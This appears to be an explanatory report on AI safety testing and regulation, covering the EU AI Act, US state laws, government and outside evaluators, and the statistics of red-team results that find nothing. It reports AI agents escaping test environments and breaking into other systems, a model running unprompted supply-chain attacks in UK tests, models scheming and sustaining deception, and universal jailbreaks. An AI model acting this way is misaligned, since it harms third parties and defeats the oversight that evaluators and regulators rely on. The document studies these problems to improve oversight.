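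The first and last conditions both depend on the company not having noticed something, so a difference that nobody looked for does not count. For example, developers might train a new model with a method that makes it much better at deceiving its testers, while the light benchmarks contain nothing about deception. The scores would match and nobody would know of a relevant difference, so the new model could be exempt from the outside evaluation most likely to reveal one.

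The reference model may not have been thoroughly examined itself. A model can serve as a reference if it has completed the Code's full assessment or if it was on the market before the chapter appeared. Companies released many models before July 2025 under their own rules, and the quality of their tests varied widely. An older model must still meet other conditions, including that there are no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable, but that condition also relies on not having found evidence of a problem.

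The exemption saves effort, including the time of outside evaluators, who are scarce. The benchmark condition rules out most models that are clearly more capable than the reference model. Signatories must also allow a wide enough margin for missing information and measurement errors. If the reference model loses its status, they have six months to find another or do the work they skipped. These limits make the exemption reasonable for a cut-down version of a well-tested model, but they do much less to justify it for a model that reached similar scores through a new kind of training.

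The company also does not have to publish a summary of its report on an exempt model, so outsiders have fewer chances to discover if the original judgement of similarity was wrong.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Office can now request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines. Fines for breaching these duties can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

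The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The other concerned safety, security, monitoring after release and independent outside evaluation, and the Commission did not name its recipients.

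Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that using outside experts to test very capable models "is an obligation of the AI Act" (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026, in Portuguese). But Article 55 requires adversarial testing without specifying who must do it. The explicit duty to use outsiders comes from the voluntary Code, subject to the two exemptions. Her statement may indicate how the Commission intends to read the Act. A company that has not signed the Code could still argue that strong internal testing satisfies the Act.

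During the summer, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, because it had received incident reports but, in Virkkunen's words, had no overall view, and had learned of some cases from the press. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies had made to their risk assessments. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If they are, some clean monitoring results will be weaker evidence of safety than before.

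By early December the AI Office had not announced a finding against either company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November.

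The case will test how far Article 55 applies to work inside a company's laboratory. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach, and the text supports both sides. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but Article 55(1)(b) covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development". If the narrower reading prevails, a company could have a dangerous accident while testing a model and not have to report it to the EU under these rules until the model goes on sale.

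### Can officials check a clean result themselves?

Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model directly, either to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how. Officials can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, even beyond what the provider's own employees have. They can require the provider to switch off logging of their activity so that the company can't see which tests they run. Independent experts working for the Commission must pass a conflict-of-interest check covering at least the previous 12 months.

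This would allow a far better check than reading a company's report. A second clean result from testers with full access, their own methods and no stake in the release would be additional evidence of safety, as long as the testers were skilled enough to find what the company had missed. But so far the Commission has said only that it has sent requests for information. In the open letter that Uuk describes, several campaign groups and researchers argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

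The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it must establish that there is an urgent risk of serious damage and that the evidence on its face shows a breach of the Act. A company whose tests found nothing doesn't have to prove anything to put its model on the market, but regulators need evidence of a violation to remove it.

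Closing a case doesn't certify a model either. The Commission can reopen proceedings if its decision relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

### The American federal duty and its end

For less than fifteen months, the United States required developers of the most powerful AI models to report red-teaming results to the Department of Commerce. President Biden created the requirement in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the government powers over industry. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

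Companies had to report how their models performed in relevant red-team tests and what they had done to improve that performance. NIST was to write guidance for the tests, and until it did, companies were to report any red-teaming they had done on a few dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and models that copy themselves.

The order gave officials information but no power to refuse a release, even after a bad result. A clean result had no legal effect except as an entry in the report. Officials who received reports from several companies could still have compared how hard each had searched for problems, which might have shown them which clean results deserved less confidence.

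The Department of Commerce proposed in September 2024 to collect such reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. In June 2026 he set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine models before release.

### California and New York regulate what companies say

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. Its main duties fall on developers that train models above the same computing threshold and have annual revenues of more than $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate and how it uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much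 outside evaluators were involved.

The statute does not require a particular test or set a result that a model must achieve. If a company's own framework relies on red-teaming, the company must do it, but the framework could specify a weak exercise. The company then reports a clean result in its published summary, and readers can judge it if the summary is detailed enough.

SB 53 also prohibits a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

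This rule could make the quality of a test legally important after the fact. Suppose a company spends three days looking for signs that its model can help make a biological weapon, finds none and truthfully publishes exactly that. If the company instead announces that the model cannot help anyone make such a weapon, it has made a claim about the risk that three days of testing may not support. Good faith alone would not protect the company, because the claim must also have been reasonable. A court would have to ask how likely the test was to find the ability if the model had it. The rule gives companies a reason to report clean results modestly, but it may also lead them to publish as little as the statute allows.

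New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that rule, a company would have wanted good clean test results because it might have had to defend its decision to deploy with them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's SB 53. New York requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's usual 15 days, and creates an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

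The table sets the European and federal rules beside the two state laws.

| Regime | Duty to test | Duty to publish | Outside check | Legal effect of a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, including adversarial testing | None in Article 55, but the provider must document its testing | The Commission may evaluate the model itself | No presumption of safety; the records help show that the provider searched |
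| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, including open-ended testing and strong elicitation | Summaries where necessary; full report to the AI Office | Independent evaluators, with two exemptions | Supports the company's justification for release; can help exempt a similar later model |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | No general duty; companies reported the results of relevant tests | None; reports went to the government | Officials could read the results | None |
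| California SB 53 | Only as the company's own published framework provides | Framework, and summaries of risk assessments | None required, but the company must disclose the role of outside evaluators | None; overstating it may be unlawful |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | State oversight office, with no approval before release | None |

### Audits and certificates

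Another state proposal, Illinois's SB 315, provides for audits. An audit that only checks whether a company followed its own framework has the same limit as the audits in the White House accord. To find out whether a clean result means much, an auditor would have to examine the test itself, for instance by running it on a model known to have the dangerous ability.

California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct by them. This responds to Desai's question about who audits the auditors, which he asked about the White House accord. Enrolment would help people identify auditors and complain about dishonest ones, but it would not show that an honest auditor knows how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

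California's SB 813 came closest to giving a clean result legal force. As introduced in 2025, it would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and their developers. Tests that found nothing could have helped a developer obtain certification, which would have counted in its favour if someone later sued over an injury or property damage. This might have been fair if the certifier had searched hard for the kind of failure that caused the harm. But developers could have chosen among competing certifiers, and a certifier that searched less hard would have found fewer reasons to refuse them.

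## What do government institutes and outside evaluators vouch for?

The British and American governments each have an institute that tests advanced AI models, often before release, and a few private organisations do similar work. These bodies report what they tried and what happened, but they do not certify models, and the company decides whether to release. Companies cite the tests in their system cards, where readers may mistake them for a kind of official approval.

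### What the two institutes do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested advanced models since November 2023. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written by AISI staff, describes their mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. Staff design and run tests meant to measure abilities that may pose risks. The institute's main audience is therefore officials, who need to know what hackers or terrorists might soon be able to do with AI, whatever happens to a particular model.

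AISI depends on the cooperation of developers, who choose whether to hand over an early version of a model, which version, and how long before launch. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). No British law requires a company to submit a model or wait for the results, so AISI can't block a release.

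AISI says its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety", in a statement quoted in the essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*. If a system card mentions that AISI tested a model, readers learn that a skilled team looked for certain dangers, but not whether the team was satisfied or whether the model poses dangers outside the team's scope.

The American institute began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and by August 2024 it had formal agreements with developers. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, the renaming was part of a year spent dismantling Biden's safety arrangements, and national security worries then led the administration to start rebuilding a version of early model testing. Carvao also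 notes that China's rules already include testing before release. The American scheme remains voluntary, so CAISI can't block a release either.

Neither institute licenses models, so neither has to decide how thorough a search must be before finding no problems is good enough. A licensing body would have to decide, because it must approve or reject each application.

### Failures that the UK institute found

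The most informative results UK AISI has published are those in which safeguards failed. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of testing in areas that matter for national security and public safety. AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. A universal jailbreak is a single method of getting past a model's safeguards that works across many harmful requests. The effort needed to find one rose 40-fold in six months.

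The 40-fold rise is good news about safeguards, but it also makes clean results easier to get. If an expert once needed half an hour to find a universal jailbreak and now needs 20 hours, a team with one working day would almost certainly have broken the old system but would probably report a clean result for the new one, even though it can still be broken.

The rise suggests that developers strengthened their safeguards between tests. It doesn't show whether AISI's findings prompted this, and developers could have released their models regardless.

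In September 2026 AISI reported on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. Testers ran a pre-release version in a simulation and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to catch hacking. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or suppliers they trust, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

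These rates show that the underlying model sometimes attacks unprompted, so any safety claim about Astra has to rely partly on the controls around it. They don't measure how often Astra would attack with its filters on, or in other scenarios.

At the lower rate, a small test can easily miss a real problem. If a model attacks in 6.3% of independent runs, a tester who makes ten runs has about a 52% chance of seeing no attack. At Astra's rate, that chance is only about 3%. Ten runs might therefore be enough to detect attacks by Astra, but they would be a poor basis for clearing GPT-5.6 Sol.

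OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, AFP reported, and AISI published its results on 28 September. OpenAI may have known about the results earlier, because the testers worked on a pre-release version, but outsiders could not have used them to argue for delaying the release.

### What companies do with the findings

Outside testing can make models safer only if somebody acts on the results. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, four researchers examined the public record to see whether this happens. They collected 449 evaluation reports dating from March 2023 to August 2026, from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 1,120 distinct findings.

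The researchers then narrowed these to 211 adverse findings that came from actual tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might be a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. They classed 179 findings as significant risks. For each of these, they checked whether the company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and linked it to the finding.

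They found no such response for 154 of the 179, or 86%. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% would include problems that a company fixed quietly, or announced a fix for without crediting the evaluator, so it is not the share of findings that companies ignored. The study also covers only published findings, and companies may treat private warnings differently. Still, the lack of documented responses makes later clean results harder to interpret. If one evaluator finds a problem and the next model passes a similar test, readers can't tell without a documented fix whether the company fixed the problem or the second test missed it.

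The researchers recommend formal rules for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, drawing on how authorities oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

### Evaluators outside government

METR tests how well models can work on their own, and Apollo Research tests for deception. According to Longterm Wiki, Apollo found that five of the six advanced models it tested schemed, meaning they covertly pursued their own aims. OpenAI's o1 kept up its deception when answering more than 85% of follow-up questions.

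METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations done in partnership with developers, including one of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and one of Claude Opus 5.5 that September. METR says it does these to understand what the models can do and to try out arrangements for third-party evaluation. It does not give approving models for release as a reason.

Industry documents also make modest claims for outside testing. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, a body that leading developers set up, states that such assessments "may help to confirm or build confidence in safety claims". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes them as "additional evidence" for claims about abilities and safeguards. In both, the company makes the claim and the outsider supports it. This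 support is useful if the outsider uses different methods, since repeating the company's test will probably repeat its mistakes.

Most of the evidence in system cards comes from the companies themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations behind them and finds that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that the public has no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies.

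### How the terms of a test weaken a clean result

Outside testers negotiate their terms with the developer. Four of these terms matter especially when the testers find nothing: what they can see, how long they have, who pays them, and who decides what they may publish.

Charnock and colleagues describe three depths of access to a model. With black-box access, testers can only send requests and read the replies, sometimes along with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access is complete and lets testers retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with deeper access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability.

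When a model fails a task, its chain of thought can help testers tell whether it refused or was unable to do it, and retraining can reveal abilities that ordinary requests don't draw out. Testers who know how the company ran its own tests can also look for what those tests left out.

Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access might be enough for a minor update. They recommend white-box access for big jumps in ability and for cases where the release decision depends on the evaluation.

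Giving evaluators deeper access could lead to leaks of a company's trade secrets or of the ways evaluators find around its filters, and supervising evaluators takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and on-site reading rooms.

Short deadlines reduce the number and quality of attempts. Given several weeks, evaluators can build tests for the particular model, find out why a test broke and rerun it, but in a few days they mostly run the tests they already have. They may also drop whole topics, as SecureBio did when it narrowed its assessment of Astra, so a clean result covers fewer dangers.

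Evaluators paid by the developer have a reason not to search too hard. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point to research on financial auditing, which finds that such incentives systematically bias results in management's favour. Their best-known example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud. This conflict of interest casts much more doubt on clean results than on reports of serious problems, which are more believable because they go against the evaluator's financial interest.

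Koivula and Tlaie propose that companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest a contribution of 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate would come to $10 million to $50 million. An assessor's income would then not depend on satisfying any one client, though some ties would remain. METR said in one of its reports that it takes no payment from AI companies, but it also disclosed that early access to models and free computing power "incentivize a cordial relationship", and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

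When a company controls which test results are published, readers can be misled even if every evaluator is honest. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that evaluators tested GPT-5 before release under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish their results. If ten teams tested a model under such terms, four found serious problems, and the company approved only the six clean reports, the public would see six tests and no failures. Companies have good reasons to remove some details, such as instructions that would help an attacker, but a right to remove those details is much narrower than a right to withhold the conclusions.

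### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like access" to the company. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of METR and SecureBio, who have a direct interest in the terms. The signatories want evaluators to have no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on what they find. They ask companies to admit several organisations with different expertise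 and to let them publish their findings, with only temporary redactions for narrow reasons such as security or privacy. They also want evaluators to be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding if their conclusions are unflattering, and to have the same access as senior employees who do similar work, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The negotiations that followed were difficult. According to a Reuters story published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work.

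Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

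This arrangement should make a clean finding from METR stronger evidence than before. Its team can see problems that never show up in a finished model's replies, and readers will know if Anthropic has cut something that METR thought they should see. The arrangement still falls short of the forum's conditions in places, because the signatories made no exception for model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks, since evaluators may also work for its competitors, and that it generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. METR's researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work, which protects secrets but leaves fewer colleagues able to check the team's conclusions.

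Other evaluators work under more restrictive terms. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic could hold back an unfavourable review, so a favourable one from SecureBio would be weaker evidence than a favourable one from METR. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. It has also planned an intermediate arrangement, in which evaluators would see less than METR does but could publish without approval.

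Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture covers model evaluations and adversarial testing. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses, which seems to conflict with the forum's condition about other commercial dealings. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The answer depends on what oversight is supposed to do. METR's publication terms are much better than those for GPT-5, but its authority has changed little, since it can warn the public about a model but can't stop its release. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued a month before the terms came out that METR was too close to Anthropic and had too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away whatever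 authority METR had.

Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank supervisors get their powers from the law, so a bank that dislikes their conclusions can't remove them. An evaluator working at a company's invitation has to consider whether a harsh report will end its access.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering a first phase of embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to make the agreements. But he argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which requires an independent auditor or evaluator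 but doesn't specify how much that party must be able to see.

If Mowshowitz is right, METR will have less access at OpenAI than at Anthropic, so a clean finding from METR will be weaker evidence about OpenAI's models than about Anthropic's. Readers will need to know what access METR had at each company. METR has promised to report the scope, access and limits of its work at Anthropic.

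## How much does a test that finds nothing prove?

Even if the testers are honest, have full access to the model and publish everything they find, readers of a clean result still need to know how many attempts the testers made, how similar those attempts were, and how often the same test catches the failure in a model that has it. They can then estimate how much the result should change their minds.

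### The rule of three

The simplest calculation comes from medicine. Suppose a system fails on a fixed share p of requests, and testers send it n requests whose results are independent. Each request passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises, so testers can calculate how high the failure rate could be before a clean result would be surprising, which statisticians usually take to mean less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so the threshold failure rate is about 3/n.

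James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If none of n patients suffers a complication, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true rate of such injuries could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 operations or 12 in 100. The rule is a good approximation even for small samples. For 20 patients it gives 15%, compared with an exact figure of 14%.

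The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) recommends that statisticians include such prior information openly. A cautious upper bound can mislead if someone later uses it as the best estimate in another calculation.

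### 520 clean answers and a million requests

AdvBench, a widely cited public set of harmful requests for testing chatbots, contains 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.57%, or one request in 174. A model that fails on 0.1% of such requests would still refuse all 520 with probability 0.999^520, or about 59%.

A service that handles a million requests a day would produce about 5,700 failures a day at the upper bound of 0.57%, and 1,000 at a true rate of 0.1%. Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure a day.

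These figures assume that all million requests resemble the test prompts, but most users never ask a chatbot for anything like the requests in AdvBench. If only one request in 1,000 is of that kind, the bound falls to about six failures a day. Whether six is tolerable depends on the harm, since six insults a day would matter far less than six working recipes for a weapon.

### The likelihood ratio

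A clean result is consistent with failure rates up to the upper bound. Statisticians measure how far the result should change someone's opinion with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio close to zero means it is strong evidence of safety. Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds.

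Suppose an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. The unsafe model passes all 520 prompts in a test 59% of the time and the acceptable one 77% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the test should now put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 44%, down from 50%. If the failure rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07 and the chance falls to about 7%. A clean result on 520 prompts is therefore useful evidence about common failures but nearly useless for rare ones.

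### Kaur's boundary

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reverses this calculation so that a developer can work out, before running a test, what it could establish. The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security firm's laboratory, and deserves the same caution as any paper of that kind. Kaur does not claim that the mathematics is new, and it is easy to check.

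Let p be the failure rate of an unsafe system, r the acceptable failure rate as a fraction of p, and τ the likelihood ratio the clean result must reach. The number of independent trials needed is approximately −ln τ / (p × (1 − r)). Kaur mostly sets r at 0.5 because safety reports most commonly claim a 50% reduction. The table shows the results of that choice.

| Failure rate if unsafe | Failures in a million such requests | Chance of passing 520 prompts | Clean trials needed to halve the odds that the system is unsafe | Clean trials needed to cut the odds tenfold |
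|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.5% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 59% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99.5% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

A failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials to test, so any limit on the number of trials also limits how low a rate can be tested. With at most 100,000 trials, a clean result can halve the odds only if the unsafe rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that no feasible benchmark can certify safety below that threshold, and that the field should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the threshold, because nobody has measured those rates well.

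Kaur also compares eight public test suites, which have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts, seven of the eight are large enough to keep its chance of passing below 5%. If it fails on 0.1%, none is large enough. Comparing two models takes more prompts. If an old model fails on 1% of prompts and a new one on 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is under 23%.

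The boundary usually depends only weakly on two assumptions, the acceptable rate and the strength of evidence required. An acceptable rate far below half the unsafe rate lowers the boundary by at most a factor of two. An acceptable rate close to the unsafe one raises it a lot, but few people would need to tell such similar systems apart. The boundary changes only in proportion to the logarithm of the strength of evidence required, which depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

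The limit of 100,000 trials is more doubtful. Human testers could hardly exceed it, but software can write prompts and judge the answers. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million real conversations in one study, and with that many independent trials the boundary would be about one in a million. What counts as "no feasible benchmark" therefore depends on the budget and will change as testing gets cheaper. Kaur's finding that the cost of testing grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate is more robust.

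### When a clean result outweighs a failure

Kaur claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than one observed failure. With 520 prompts and r at 0.5, this happens when the unsafe rate is above about 0.13%. At 1%, Kaur calculates that the clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure on a logarithmic scale.

Kaur's headline claim is correct but easily misunderstood. If the unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and the acceptable one on 0.5%, testers should expect about five failures from the unsafe model and between two and three from the acceptable one. One failure is fewer than either, so it is evidence that the model is acceptable. Kaur's example therefore compares two results that both favour safety, and zero failures is unsurprisingly the stronger evidence. One failure becomes evidence that the model is unsafe only when the unsafe rate is below about 0.27%.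 Kaur notes this change but leaves it out of the headline claim.

A clean result conflicts with a single failure and outweighs it only between 0.13% and 0.27%. At 0.2%, for instance, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.59, and a single failure multiplies them by 1.19. Below 0.13%, the single failure outweighs the clean result.

These figures also depend heavily on r. With r at 0.5, one failure can at most double the odds that the model is unsafe, because an unsafe model is only twice as likely to produce it. If the acceptable rate were a hundredth of the unsafe one, a single failure could multiply the odds by almost a hundred. The range in which a clean result outweighs a conflicting failure would then run from about 0.45% to 0.89%. Anyone using Kaur's comparison therefore has to define an acceptable failure rate first.

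All of this concerns how often a system fails, not whether it can ever fail in a given way. One reproduced failure is still enough to show that it can. Kaur gives a test that finds nothing a likelihood ratio near 1 on that question, meaning it is barely evidence either way, because a model that fails extremely rarely would almost always pass, as would a model that never fails.

### A test that gives the same result for safe and unsafe systems

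A skilled team can be much more informative than a list of prompts. Suppose its campaigns break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign that fails to break a system then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, for unsafe versus acceptable. If unsafe systems failed on 0.1% of a fixed benchmark's prompts and acceptable systems on 0.05%, the benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence.

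A red team that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 90% of acceptable ones is equally likely to fail against either kind. Its failure to break a system therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of which kind it faced. If the team breaks 85% of acceptable systems instead, its failure is only slightly better evidence. Five clean campaigns by that team are together weaker evidence than one clean campaign by a team that also breaks 90% of unsafe systems but rarely breaks acceptable ones.

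A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make a clean result meaningful. A system that the team can break may still be acceptable, because "acceptable" usually refers to risk in use. A team that can study a model for months and retrain it may break almost any model, including one that ordinary criminals would never manage to misuse.

Kaur's percentages are illustrations, not measurements of real teams. The rate for acceptable systems is especially hard to measure because someone first has to establish that a system is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit when no estimate of that rate is available.

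### What breaks the arithmetic

The rule of three and Kaur's boundary both assume independent trials drawn from the requests that matter. Real tests violate these assumptions in several ways, nearly all of which make a clean result weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of prompts.

Test writers often produce prompts by rewording a few templates. If a model refuses one request for a phishing email, it will probably refuse the same request with a different bank's name in it, so the second refusal adds little evidence. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* how to adjust for groups of related prompts when measuring an average score. If the results within each group always agree, each group counts as one trial. For 520 prompts made from 20 templates, the upper bound would then rise from 0.57% to 14%.

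The usual correction for less extreme cases divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent prompts and the bound is roughly 2%. Kaur points out that this correction is only approximate when the test finds no failures. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) finds that prompts in widely used benchmarks depend on one another, and that treating them as independent systematically overstates the number of independent prompts.

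Developers can also report failures per prompt, even though the rate per response is what matters to users. Anthropic reported in 2023 that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were that bad, so the failure rate per response can't be calculated from the published figures.

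Test prompts may also differ from what users send. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another public test suite, with about 9,000 real messages to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble the messages of real attackers, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of those. Without some reason to think the test resembles real use, a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use, however many prompts the testers sent.

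*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy that OpenAI now uses. Staff take recent conversations with an older model, remove its last answer and have the new model write a replacement. They count the bad answers to estimate how often the new model will give them in real use, and check the estimate after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, though some errors were about ten times larger.

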